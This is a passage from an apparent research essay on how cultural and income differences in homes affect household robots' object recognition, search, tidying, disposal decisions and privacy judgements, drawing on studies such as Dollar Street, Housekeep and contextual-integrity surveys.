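Pictures of kitchens and bedrooms also varied less than those of any other subject. Basu and colleagues used a score that estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains, so a set of identical pictures scores 1. Averaged over countries, kitchens and bedrooms scored 4.6 and shops scored 16.4. Kitchens may look more alike than shops, but people probably also prefer to publish pictures of new or freshly cleaned kitchens. Countries with more kitchen pictures had only slightly more varied ones (a correlation of 0.36),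 so adding pictures from a country does not guarantee a wider range of its kitchens.

### Simulated homes

Researchers also train and test robots in simulated buildings. Matterport3D and HM3D, two of the collections used in the ESC experiments, include only buildings that someone scanned with a 3D camera and had a reason to share, so the homes are unlikely to be a representative sample of any country's housing. The room labels include a garage, a playroom and an exercise room, which suggests large houses with fairly wealthy owners but does not identify a country.

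Another widely used simulator, AI2-THOR, has 120 rooms that were not reconstructed from real homes, according to a comparison of robot tests in *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021). A designer, or the designer's software, chose where to put objects such as the kettle in these rooms.

BEHAVIOR is a test made up of 100 chores in 15 simulated homes whose furniture layouts approximate those of real ones. Srivastava and colleagues wanted chores that people really do, so they took them from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks Americans how they spend their days. They also kept the mix of chores close to the survey's, as far as the simulator allowed. The survey is a better basis than the researchers' own guesses, especially for American homes. But chores that take up hours elsewhere, such as fetching water or tending a charcoal stove, would enter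 the test only to the extent that Americans do them.

Srivastava and colleagues recognised that a chore's definition can differ by time, place or person. BEHAVIOR describes each chore in a formal language as a starting state and a goal, for example that every plate is inside a cupboard. It comes with two definitions of each chore, and researchers can add more. Someone could write a version of tidying the bedroom in which the bedding ends up rolled in a corner, but the simulator would also need a model of the right bedding. Its 1,217 object models fall into 391 categories, which follow WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning.

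### The Dollar Street test of 2019

Dollar Street, a collection of photographs run by the Swedish foundation Gapminder, shows the same everyday items, such as toothbrushes and stoves, in homes around the world. It records each household's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In 2019, DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it to test six recognition systems in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a neural network trained only on public data. The photographs showed 117 kinds of item in 264 homes across 54 countries. A system succeeded if human judges thought any of its top five labels matched the item.

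All six systems recognised objects more accurately in richer homes. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with more than $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those in the United States.

DeVries and colleagues identified two main causes by examining the mistakes. Some objects look different from one home to another. When the systems labelled soap in a British home, two of them suggested a soap dispenser, but for soap in a Nepali home they suggested cheese, bread and other foods. Other objects look familiar but appear in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home that has no bathroom. If a system has mostly learned from toothbrushes beside washbasins, it comes to rely partly on the washbasin to recognise a toothbrush.

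An object in an unexpected place can be harder for a search system like ESC to find and to recognise. If a toothbrush is on a kitchen shelf, the robot still looks in the bathroom first, because the language model rates that as the more likely place. When the robot eventually passes the shelf, the vision model may identify the toothbrush with less confidence.

DeVries and colleagues traced both causes back to the training pictures. They looked up the locations of photographs in three standard collections, ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. The builders of such collections had usually started from a list of English words and searched for pictures with those tags. Searching for "spices" on the photo site Flickr brought up visibly different pictures in Hindi and in English, so a collection built from English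 words misses many of the Hindi ones.

Part of the measured gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street uses one list of items for every household, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show a pot that a poorer family uses to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object correctly, but the test may count that answer as wrong.

### Newer models

All six systems are long out of date, but the gap remains. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes an image encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers that a language model can use. The encoder's accuracy on Dollar Street differed by 28 to 33 points between the best and worst income groups, depending on the version. The gaps for its predecessor were only slightly larger, typically by less than a point. The 2019 gap was about a third as large, but it isn't directly comparable because that test accepted any of five labels and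 let human judges decide what counted as a match.

More training data helps somewhat. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest model's error rate in labelling household items from Dollar Street fell from 50.0% to 47.4% as the pool of training images grew to 100 billion. In a second version of the test, it fell from 64.6% to 53.7%.

Better models do not necessarily narrow the gap either. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well image classifiers will handle unfamiliar pictures, and includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The classifiers its method rated highest were more accurate for every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes. If that pattern holds for robots, each new generation will work better in poor homes than the last, but the gap between poor and rich homes will widen.

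These results come from encoders and classifiers. The general-purpose models that began to control robots in the autumn of 2026 may do better, because they can describe a scene at length and reason about what an unfamiliar object might be for, but the Dollar Street tests did not include them.

Other tasks give some indication of how full VLMs behave, though the models tested were mostly older. In *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), four VLMs had to name the city in a street photograph. They were right for 56.5% of pictures from a group of mainly Western countries and 37.4% of pictures from Africa. The gap was 26.8 points for GPT-4o but 9.7 for Gemini, so a developer's choices can probably change it a lot. But naming a city is a different skill from recognising a kettle, so a model could be bad at one and good at the other.

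### Income and culture

Comparisons between countries mix the effects of how much money people have with the effects of how they live. The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of household items that a model recognises in two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in richer homes | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy in poorer homes | 75% | 65% |
| Share of photographs from richer homes | 80% | 20% |
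| Overall accuracy | 87% | 68% |

The overall gap is 19 points, but among homes of similar income the model does only ten points worse in country B. The other nine points arise because more of B's photographs come from poorer homes. Even the ten-point gap would not be purely cultural, since climate, building styles and the brands in local shops also differ between countries. DeVries and colleagues found a gap of 15 to 20 points between the United States and Somalia or Burkina Faso, which is also an overall gap, not one between homes of similar income. They reported that income appeared to matter in its own right.

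Income and culture can each make a home unfamiliar to a robot. A family may keep its toothbrushes outside a bathroom because it can't afford a home with one, in which case the same difficulty should appear in poor households everywhere, including American ones. A robot would also have trouble in the home of a rich family that prefers to sleep on floor mats. Rich households are likely to buy robots first, so the cultural part of the gap may show up in sales and complaints long before the part due to income.

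A shortage of pictures can affect rich and poor countries alike. *RICE-VL* (2025) tested six VLMs on more than 28,000 questions about 11 South-East Asian countries, across 14 categories of cultural content. Accuracy was lower for less represented countries such as Timor-Leste, one of the poorest in the region, and Brunei, one of the richest, both of which have small populations. Their size might matter because, in Basu and colleagues' counts, the number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with the total size of its economy (0.84 in the largest collection) but only weakly with income per person (0.22).

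The models do not always do best on Western objects. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how VLMs describe museum objects, reports that the culture behind an object was identifiable from its original image in 80% of cases for East Asia, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas. Museum pieces are a poor proxy for kitchen equipment, but the result is a reason not to assume that accuracy simply rises with wealth.

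### Labels that describe a function

One response to the labelling problem is to label objects by what they are used for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does this for a larger version of Dollar Street, with 38,479 photographs from 63 countries. A Western bed, a Nepali charpai (a woven cot) and a Malawian straw mat are all labelled as objects for sleeping. The atlas links 288 objects to 46 functions, and each of its 367 entries cites at least one published source, usually an ethnography. Charcoal appears under cooking and also under cleaning teeth, with a photograph from Malawi.

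GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of what objects are for, so the labels could reflect a language model's assumptions. To check, Nwatu and colleagues asked 21 people in seven countries whether the descriptions fitted a sample of photographs. The participants approved 90% of those descriptions.

According to GPT-4o's comparison of the original and new labels, on average about 38% of the photographs under an original label showed something else. Nwatu and colleagues also looked for the atlas's 100 rarest objects, such as a calabash and an earthen pot, in the label lists of seven well-known image collections. ImageNet had 8 of them, COCO had 2 and OpenImages had 61, while 34 appeared in none of the seven. Some of those 34 may be listed under another name.

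Nwatu and colleagues then tested whether labelling objects by function helps a model. They used CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well text fits a picture. For each of 270 items, CLIP had to pick out the right photographs from the whole collection, first from the item's name ("bed") and then from its function ("an object that provides a place to sleep"). They measured recall, the share of the correct photographs that CLIP found. Using functions instead of names reduced the recall gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points. When they repeated the test with SigLIP 2, a newer model, the reduction was 11 points.

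Overall recall fell, however, so at least part of the narrowing of the gap must have come from worse results in richer homes. When asked for objects that clean dishes, for example, CLIP returned dishes and cutlery, because it responds strongly to single nouns and often fails to capture how the words in a phrase relate. Prompts that combined the name and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. They clearly raised recall for poorer homes and slightly lowered it for richer ones.

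This suggests that when a robot can't find an object, it could look for something that serves the same function. If someone asks it to put a blanket on the bed and it finds no bed, it could look for the place where people sleep. Newer language models interpret such phrases much better than CLIP does. But the function alone doesn't identify the object the person meant, since a room may contain a sofa, a mat and a cot that people can all sleep on.

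### Searching for a washing machine

A robot may recognise an object and still look for it in the wrong place. In this invented example, a robot is looking for a washing machine that could be in any of four rooms. Its prior fits the homes in its data, but it now works in a region where most washing machines are in the kitchen.

| Room | Robot's prior | True share | Robot's search order | Best order |
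|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility room | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1st | 2nd |
| Bathroom | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Kitchen | 0.15 | 0.70 | 3rd | 1st |
| Balcony | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4th | 4th |

Where the prior is right, the average number of rooms the robot has to search is

0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.65

In the new region, the same order takes

0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.70 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.65

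The best order for the region, starting with the kitchen, would take 1.50 rooms per search. The wrong prior therefore makes the robot check a little over one extra room per search.

Within a single home, a robot can soon make up for a wrong first guess by searching. If the washing machine is in the kitchen, a robot that checks the utility room and the bathroom first will find it in the third room. If it remembers the location, it will only have to check one room in later searches of that home.

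The prior improves only if the robot, or a group of robots that share what they learn, can count results from several homes. Suppose the robot treats its prior as equivalent to 10 homes already seen, with 6 machines in utility rooms, 2 in bathrooms, 1.5 in kitchens and 0.5 on balconies. In each new home, it adds one to the count for the room where the machine turns out to be. If new homes follow the true shares, the kitchen overtakes the bathroom after about one home, and the average search drops to 2.05 rooms. After about nine homes, the kitchen also overtakes the utility room, and the robot has the best search order. A robot that treated its prior as equivalent to 100 homes would need about 82 new homes to reach that order.

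All this assumes the robot recognises the machine when it searches the right room. In some kitchens, the washing machine sits behind a cupboard door that matches the other units. Suppose the robot's software assumes a 90% chance of detecting the machine in any room that contains it. The robot checks the utility room, the bathroom and the kitchen, and misses the machine behind the kitchen cupboard door. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.41 for the utility room, 0.34 for the balcony, 0.14 for the bathroom and 0.10 for the kitchen. If the robot keeps choosing the most likely room, it does not return to the kitchen until its seventh search.

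Here, looking has made the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose instead that its calculation used the correct detection rate for kitchens like this one, only three in ten machines. After the same three checks, it would give the kitchen a probability of 0.45, higher than any other room, and could go back and open the cupboards. The recognition gap matters so much for search because a robot that overestimates its detection rate in unfamiliar homes can rule out the right room.

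### Who is filming housework now

Developers are now paying for a new kind of data, videos that people film of their own hands doing housework with a phone or camera strapped to their heads. These videos could change whose homes robots learn from, although developers use them mainly to teach robots how to move. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a Californian company, has about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries and receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) describes a medical student in Nigeria and a tutor in Delhi who film for the company.

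India has become a major source of video of household tasks for training robots. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a woman in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, for an hour of video of herself doing chores such as slicing mangoes in her kitchen. Companies were still paying men and women across the country for such recordings in October, according to Hadid's *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (2026).

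Videos from India do not always show Indian homes, however. Objectways, the company that buys the Chennai videos, also runs a studio where workers film in fully furnished mock apartments. After several thousand hours of filming, the company changes the wallpaper for variety. Its clients ask for tasks such as folding clothes and making coffee or sandwiches. One worker, who was folding towels on almost every part of a bed, told reporters that she records about 90 videos a day.

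Customer demand also shifts the data back towards the United States. Yang reports that 90% of Objectways' customers are American. Some expect Americans to be the first to buy humanoid robots, so they pay extra for videos from American homes, even though wages in the United States can be three times those in India or Vietnam. The company's founder told Yang that it collects videos all over the world because Indian kitchens and brooms are very different from American ones, but that the right mix depends on where the robots will go first.

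Chinese companies film in their own country. Rest of World reports that the online retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to produce 10 million hours of training data in two years, partly by paying residents of one neighbourhood to film their chores. At its reported rate, Micro1 would collect fewer than four million hours in that time. If JD.com meets its target, one Chinese city could supply more of this data than the 71 countries in Micro1's network, and the data would still be skewed, but in a different way.

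Some of the Chinese data comes from outside homes. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, found that advertised jobs were based in company training facilities or other designated places. Yang reports plans for at least 60 robot training centres. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes workers who wear sensors in factories and supermarkets as well as homes.

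A few robots collect their own data in homes. Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* (2026) shows one working beside a human cleaner in a Beijing flat, for a service run by 58.com and the robot maker X Square. A customer told Rest of World that X Square's robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing and another hour to arrange his shoes, while a housekeeper did most of the chores. Such robots record where people keep their shoes, but only in the homes of customers willing to pay for a slow robot and let it film.

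It is still unclear how much these videos will help in unfamiliar homes. Yang cites a report by the chip designer Nvidia that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training raised its success on tasks such as rolling T-shirts by more than 50%. Those tasks require manual skill, and a robot can learn to roll a T-shirt without learning which drawer it goes in. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World there was not yet enough evidence that such data would produce robots that work in any environment.

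The number of hours is also a poor measure of variety. The student in Nigeria lives in a studio flat and struggles to film anything except ironing, and an engineering student in India repeatedly folds the same clothes on his balcony. In Shandong, Gao Bo films herself doing chores for six hours a day, and her flat is now spotless, so a robot that learns from her videos will rarely see an ordinary mess.

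## What counts as dirty, untidy or worthless?

Even a robot that has seen thousands of messes must still decide what makes each one a mess. To follow an instruction like "clean the kitchen", it must judge whether an object is unhygienic, such as a chopping board with raw chicken juice on it; out of place, such as a clean toy on the worktop; or worthless, such as an empty crisp packet. People wash the chopping board, put the toy away and throw out the packet, so a robot that confuses these judgements will choose the wrong action. For example, it might throw away the toy because it was lying among crumbs.

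An object can also be dirty, untidy or worthless without being all three. Muddy boots on a boot rack are dirty but in their place, and an expired voucher pinned neatly to a noticeboard is worthless but tidy. The evidence on hygiene and shoes comes from surveys of people, while the evidence on tidiness comes mostly from online questionnaires and simulation, plus one robot in a laboratory flat.

### Dirt as matter out of place

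The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that dirt is "matter out of place". On her account, nothing is dirty in itself. People sort things into categories, each with a proper place, and call something dirt when it breaks that order. Shoes become dirt when someone puts them on a dining table, and food becomes dirt when it lands on a shirt. If Douglas is right, a robot cannot tell what is dirty from the object alone, because it also has to know how the household orders its things.

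A family that bans shoes indoors but keeps an old kitchen sponge is not ranking things by germs alone. The sponge may carry more bacteria than anything else in the room, even when it is beside the sink where the family keeps it. HowStuffWorks' *Should You Always Take Off Your Shoes in Your Home?* acknowledges that worn shoes bring germs indoors but adds that the kitchen already has worse ones. Many people would also object to new shoes on the dining table, even though the shoes have never touched the street.

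Douglas knew about this objection, pointing out that ideas of dirt are much older than the discovery of bacteria, and she deliberately set disease aside to see what remained. Her account seems better understood as covering what people find dirty, which only partly overlaps with what makes them ill. If it were extended to say that bacteria are out of place in a sponge, "out of place" would just mean "harmful", and the household's own order would explain nothing. For a robot, whether the sponge contains bacteria is a factual question, although its camera can't see them, while whether new shoes on the table are disgusting is a normative question whose answer depends on who lives there.

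### Hygiene norms in 56 countries

The International Study of Metanorms asked people in 56 countries about hygiene, mostly in 2019. Participants ticked the situations in which they thought people should wash their hands and the places where they thought spitting was inappropriate (Eriksson, Dickins and Strimling, *Global sex differences in hygiene norms and their relation to sex equality*, 2022). Middlesex University's *MDX research discovers link between hygiene habits and value of self-control* (2021) gives the averages for 19,865 participants.

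| People should wash their hands | Share | People should not spit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After defecating | 92.1% | On the kitchen floor | 84.2% |
| After urinating | 90.8% | In a public swimming pool | 80.5% |
| Before eating | 88.1% | On the pavement | 70.5% |
| After coming home | 66.7% | In the kitchen sink | 56.6% |
| After eating | 53.1% | On a football field | 46.9% |
| After shaking hands | 19.2% | In a forest | 27.8% |

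The questionnaire asked what people should do, so the figures measure norms and not behaviour, although the university's announcement describes these as things people would do. Nearly all participants agreed that people should wash after using the toilet, but more than two in five did not object to spitting in the kitchen sink. A robot that rinses vegetables in the sink may need to know whether its household accepts spitting there.

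Countries where people valued self-control more had stricter norms for most of the behaviours. Only a few norms were stricter where people perceived a greater threat from disease. This gives Douglas some support, since one would expect the threat of disease to matter more if hygiene norms were simply a defence against germs. However, the measures were crude. People counted as valuing self-control if they ticked "feeling of responsibility" as an especially important quality for children to learn, and as perceiving a threat if they ticked "diseases" in a list of dangers to their society.

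People in the same country also disagree. Eriksson and colleagues found that women had stricter norms than men almost everywhere, with clear exceptions in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. On average, the difference was 9 percentage points for washing hands after coming home and 4.5 points for spitting in the kitchen sink. About 80% of the participants in their analysis were students, and the average age was 25, so the survey is probably less informative about the people who do most of the cleaning in family homes.

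Some of these norms have since changed. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries before and after the virus appeared. Handwashing norms became stricter, while most other norms showed no reliable change. According to *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* (2023), the change affected only two of the 13 hygiene questions, which asked about washing after coming home and after shaking hands. The table's figures for these two questions are therefore probably too low for 2020.

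The Swedish study also shows how hard it can be to guess a family's norms from where its members live or come from. Swedes have looser hygiene norms than people in most countries. The researchers surveyed 447 recent immigrants from 12 countries, including China, Iran, Poland and Brazil, and found them stricter about handwashing and spitting than both Swedes and people in their home countries. On toothbrushing, they were stricter than Swedes and about as strict as people in their home countries. The researchers had expected the immigrants' norms to fall between those of the two groups.

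The researchers suggest that newcomers, unsure of the local norms, err on the side of strictness because seeming unhygienic risks disgust and gossip, while seeming too clean risks little. They did not test this explanation directly, and the samples from single countries were too small to compare. If the explanation is right, a robot that is unsure about hygiene could sensibly do the same, even if that means washing a cup that doesn't need it. This strategy would work badly for tidying and disposal, where being too strict means moving or losing people's belongings.

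### Shoes indoors

Taking off shoes at the door is customary in Japan and Turkey, but descriptions of the custom don't show how many households follow it. Polls from the United States and the United Kingdom give numbers, but their questions differ, so their results aren't comparable.

CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* reports that nearly two in three of the 1,181 adults surveyed in May 2023 said they take their shoes off at home. A 2018 poll cited by HowStuffWorks put the figure at 87%, probably because it also counted people who only sometimes do. In the United Kingdom, the shoe retailer Deichmann surveyed 4,691 adults and found that 17.7% regularly wear outdoor shoes in the house and another 25.5% sometimes do. Together, the two groups made up 62% in Northern Ireland, compared with 43% in the UK as a whole.

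Survey results about guests are more useful for a robot. Two thirds of Americans who take off their own shoes told CBS News that they do not ask visitors to do the same. YouGov's *A third of hosts who always take off their own shoes never* similarly reports that only 26% of people who always take off their shoes at home expect guests to do so. When YouGov asked 1,000 adults what they preferred visitors to do, 59% wanted guests to do whatever was comfortable, 24% preferred shoes off and 17% preferred them on.

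A robot that saw residents walking around in socks and then asked a visitor to remove their shoes would be wrong in most such American homes. It would be right more often with younger hosts, since nearly half of adults under 30 ask guests to take their shoes off and very few people over 45 do. The robot would have to learn from the residents what they expect of guests, because their socks show only what they do themselves.

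### How tidiness became a score

Researchers who want to train a robot to tidy need a way to score the result. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used simulated test in which a robot enters an untidy house without being told what is wrong. It has to find the misplaced objects and put each one somewhere suitable. The standard for "suitable" came from 372 people paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Kant and colleagues do not state which countries these people lived in.

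Each person saw an object, such as a salt shaker, and a room, such as a kitchen. They sorted the room's surfaces and containers into three groups: places the object would be after tidying, places it would be before tidying, and places it was unlikely to be at all. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room. In the test, a place is correct for an object if more than half of them put it in the "after" group, and the object is misplaced there if more than half chose "before".

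In an invented example, ten annotators vote on where a bag of rice belongs, and the majority answer is taken as correct. Six choose the cupboard and consider rice on the worktop untidy. The other four keep their rice on the worktop and mark that as correct. The worktop then counts as a misplacement, and a robot that moves the rice to the cupboard gets full marks. In the homes of the other four, the same robot would put the rice away every day. If those four shared a cultural background, the test would have scored a cultural difference as an error, but nobody can check whether this happened without knowing the annotators' countries.

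The annotators often disagreed. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Even after the researchers dropped the two of every ten answers that agreed least with the rest, about 90% of the data had only "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.60. The annotators agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

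The disagreement also shows up in the scores. When Kant and colleagues gave a simulated robot perfect knowledge of the house and the majority's answers, it placed every object correctly, but on average only about 65% of the annotators had marked its chosen place as correct. Kant and colleagues consider the data a good standard because it reflects what most annotators agreed on. That is reasonable for comparing robots, but a robot with a perfect score could still annoy many of the people it works for.

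Housekeep covers only what is out of place. The annotators had to assume that plates were clean, packaged food unopened and fruit fresh. The robot can only pick things up and put them down, so it cannot throw anything away. The list of objects includes an Easter basket and a sushi mat, but no incense burner or prayer mat.

Kant and colleagues also tested a language model's judgments of tidiness by using RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to rank possible places for an object. They scored how consistently the correct places came first. Without extra training, the model scored 0.42 on unfamiliar kinds of object, slightly below the 0.46 for a random order. After training on the annotators' answers for other objects, it scored 0.81. Most of its usable information about tidiness therefore came from a few hundred annotators, not from web text. Current models are far more capable and would probably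 need less of this training.

Later work turned the majority's answers into a reward. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) gave a language model +1 for putting an object in a correct place, −1 for removing one from a correct place, and 0 otherwise, then retrained it on the plans that earned a positive reward. Its success rate in Housekeep was more than 30% higher than that of earlier planners, though some of the gain may have come from plans the robot could carry out more reliably. The preferences were those of Housekeep's annotators, not of anyone living in the house, although Han and colleagues describe the method as adapting to user preferences. Neither study compared cultures.

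An older approach keeps people's preferences separate. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, surveyed more than 1,200 people online and named cultural background as one reason why they organise things differently. Their system predicts whether a person wants two objects in the same container, on a scale from 0 (apart) to 1 (together):

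prediction = overall average + adjustment for the pair + adjustment for the person + match between the person and the pair

The last term comes from patterns among people who sort things in similar ways, for instance by shape or by function. Suppose the overall average is 0.5. Salt and pepper add 0.3 because most people keep them together, and this person's tendency to separate things subtracts 0.05. If people with similar habits usually keep salt by the stove and pepper with the spices, the last term might be −0.35. The prediction is then 0.40, and the robot keeps them apart, unlike most people.

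*Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (Iyer, Pal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to a real robot in a laboratory flat. The robot took a mug to the kitchen when it used one person's profile from the data, and to the living room when it used another's. The method has to fill in many answers that people never gave, and some of the results look more like errors than preferences. The first person's profile, for example, puts bleach in the living room and a box of gelatin in the office.

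### What an object is worth

Deciding whether something is worthless takes different knowledge from deciding where it belongs. Resale price is the easiest part to find, because a robot with internet access can look up what a used lamp or a bag of scrap copper sells for locally. Reuse value depends on the household's plans. An empty jam jar has almost no resale value, and one family may throw it out while another fills it with chutney every autumn. A row of clean, empty jars on a shelf is a good sign that the family reuses them, but a robot can't infer much from a single jar beside the sink.

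Sentimental value is often invisible. A child's drawing, a cinema ticket or a chipped cup may look like rubbish, and two people in the same home may disagree about whether it is. Religious value can depend on how an object has been used. A marigold in a vase is a decoration, but one that has been offered at a home shrine may need special treatment even after it withers. Many Hindu families put such flowers in a river or under a tree rather than in the household rubbish. A robot could therefore offend a family by putting the old flowers in the kitchen bin, even if the family wanted them removed.

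Housekeep can't show whether language models judge these kinds of value less accurately in some cultures than in others, because it doesn't involve throwing anything away. Models underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies, so they may also underestimate how much societies differ in what people keep. This is only an inference, because the estimates of everyday norms didn't cover household objects.

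### A jar by the sink

Suppose a robot finds a rinsed jam jar beside the sink and estimates a 90% chance that it is rubbish. It can leave the jar, put it in a box for the family to check, or throw it away. The numbers below are invented and measure inconvenience to the family.

| Action | Cost if the jar is rubbish | Cost if someone wants it | Average cost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
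| Put it in the box | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 20 | 2.00 |

The box is the best choice, even though the jar is probably rubbish. If *p* is the probability that the jar is rubbish, the box beats leaving the jar when

0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) < *p*

which holds when *p* is above 0.80. Throwing it away beats the box when

20(1 − *p*) < 0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which holds only when *p* is above about 0.973. The robot needs much more certainty to discard the jar because the family can take it back out of the box but may never recover it from the rubbish. Even 97.3% is not very safe for a robot that makes this decision often. If it threw away ten objects a week at exactly that level of confidence, it would lose about 14 things a year that someone wanted.

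A robot that is rarely certain will fill many boxes, which creates clutter and leaves the work to the family. If someone is at home, asking may be better. Suppose the interruption counts as a loss of 0.3 and the answer is always correct. At 90%, asking is better than all three actions, and the robot should throw the jar away without asking only when *p* is above 0.985.

Suppose the robot finds withered flowers in a dish at a home shrine and estimates a 98% chance that they are rubbish. The penalty might be 200 for throwing them away by mistake and 50 for moving them to the box by mistake, because taking an offering from the shrine can itself be an offence that putting it back does not undo. The average penalty is then 0.98 for leaving the flowers, 1.49 for the box and 4 for the bin, so the robot should leave them alone or ask. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on the household's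 beliefs as well as on whether the object still exists.

These calculations protect the family only if the probabilities are roughly right. If nearly all the withered flowers in the robot's training data were rubbish, it might start out 99.9% sure that these are rubbish too. It would then calculate the average harm of throwing them away as only 0.2, and throw them away. If seven in ten families with such a shrine would object, the true average harm would be 140. Requiring the robot to be more certain before it acts does little to help when its prior is wrong but close to 100%. A designer could instead forbid the robot to remove anything from a shrine without asking, but the robot would still have to recognise the shrine, which may be only a small dish on a hall shelf.

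## What counts as private in a home?

The dish on the hall shelf may also be private. A family may let a robot dust around it but not want a visiting plumber to hear what it is for. A robot that moves through a home with a camera picks up many such facts, and it has to judge whom it may tell, what it may handle in front of other people and which doors it may open. The evidence on these judgements comes from surveys, interviews, and tests of models on written scenes, generated pictures and simulated buildings, and none of it comes from robots in inhabited homes.

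### Who may tell whom

Information can be private even when several people know it. A doctor, a pharmacist and usually a parent know about a teenager's prescription without violating the teenager's privacy. The theory of *contextual integrity* explains this by treating privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* defines privacy norms by five features of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the *transmission principle* (the terms on which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent). A flow that breaks the norms of its setting violates privacy, even if the information is harmless or many people already have it.

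Suppose a robot is putting laundry away in a sixteen-year-old girl's bedroom and sees a box of antidepressants. Later, her grandmother, who lives with the family, asks the robot whether the girl is taking any medicine. The table describes this flow of information under two invented sets of family expectations.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot | The robot |
| Recipient | A grandmother who helps raise the children | A grandmother who shares the house |
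| Subject | A child in the care of all the adults | A young person in charge of her own treatment |
| Type | A family health matter | A personal medical detail |
| Terms | Adults share what they need to look after her | Only with her consent |
| Proper answer | Tell the grandmother | Decline to answer |

The robot's camera would record the same box and the same people in both homes, but the families differ in how they understand the grandmother's role and the terms on which health information is shared. The robot can't correct this kind of normative prior by looking, and a model trained mostly on text about families like B would get family A wrong.

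Changing one feature can reverse the answer. If the girl were unconscious and a paramedic asked the same question, both families would presumably want the robot to reply.

A refusal can also reveal the answer, if the robot says "no" when there is no medicine and "I can't discuss that" when there is. To protect the girl, the robot would have to decline every question about another person's health, including the harmless ones, and family A would find that obstructive.

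Telling someone is the last of several steps at which the robot could go wrong. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a paper on robot tutors, draws on a distinction by Dietrich and colleagues between sensing, interpreting and sharing. The robot may see the box by accident, look up what the drug treats and then mention it to someone. Some families would accept the robot seeing the box but object to the lookup, even if the robot never told anyone.

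### Outsiders, relatives and rooms

Privacy from outsiders concerns what information leaves the household, for instance to the robot's manufacturer, an advertiser, the police or the plumber. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) reports a survey in which people rated how acceptable different flows of data from smart-home devices were. The flows varied by recipient, type of information and terms of sharing. A positive average rating means a flow was acceptable, and a negative one means it was unacceptable.

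| Recipient or terms | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|
| The owner's immediate family | 0.49 to 1.38 |
| With the owner's consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| In an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| An internet provider | −1.53 to 0.83 |
| A government intelligence agency | −1.52 to 0.58 |
| Used for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

The ranges for internet providers and intelligence agencies cross zero, so whether either recipient is acceptable depends on the terms, as contextual integrity predicts. Advertising was unacceptable in every combination.

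The survey is less useful for privacy between members of a household, because it treats the immediate family as a single recipient and gives the device's owner the power to consent. In the medicine example, the owner is probably a parent. A robot that followed the survey's averages would tell the parents anything it learned about their daughter without needing her consent.

*Our business, not the robot's*, by Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, reports a workshop with six families in which parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with a robot collecting and sharing information. Six families are too few to show how common such differences are. *For You, Not for Everyone* cites a study of robot coaching in which people found it more appropriate for the robot to share information about them with a human coach if it asked them first. The paper concludes that a familiar person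 is not a proper recipient of such information just because they are present.

Engineers have tried to build this kind of discretion into robots. *CONFIDANT* (2022) describes a program that controls how a social robot answers when one person asks about another. In an online study, 95 people in the United States watched filmed conversations in 12 scenarios and judged whether the robot's replies respected privacy and the norms of conversation. Families in other countries may judge the same replies differently.

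Contextual integrity fits access to rooms less well. One could describe a robot entering an occupied bathroom as a flow of information to its camera, but many people would object even if the robot had no camera, because they want to be alone. A robot could therefore intrude even if it never shared anything it learned.

### Bathrooms, groceries and allergies

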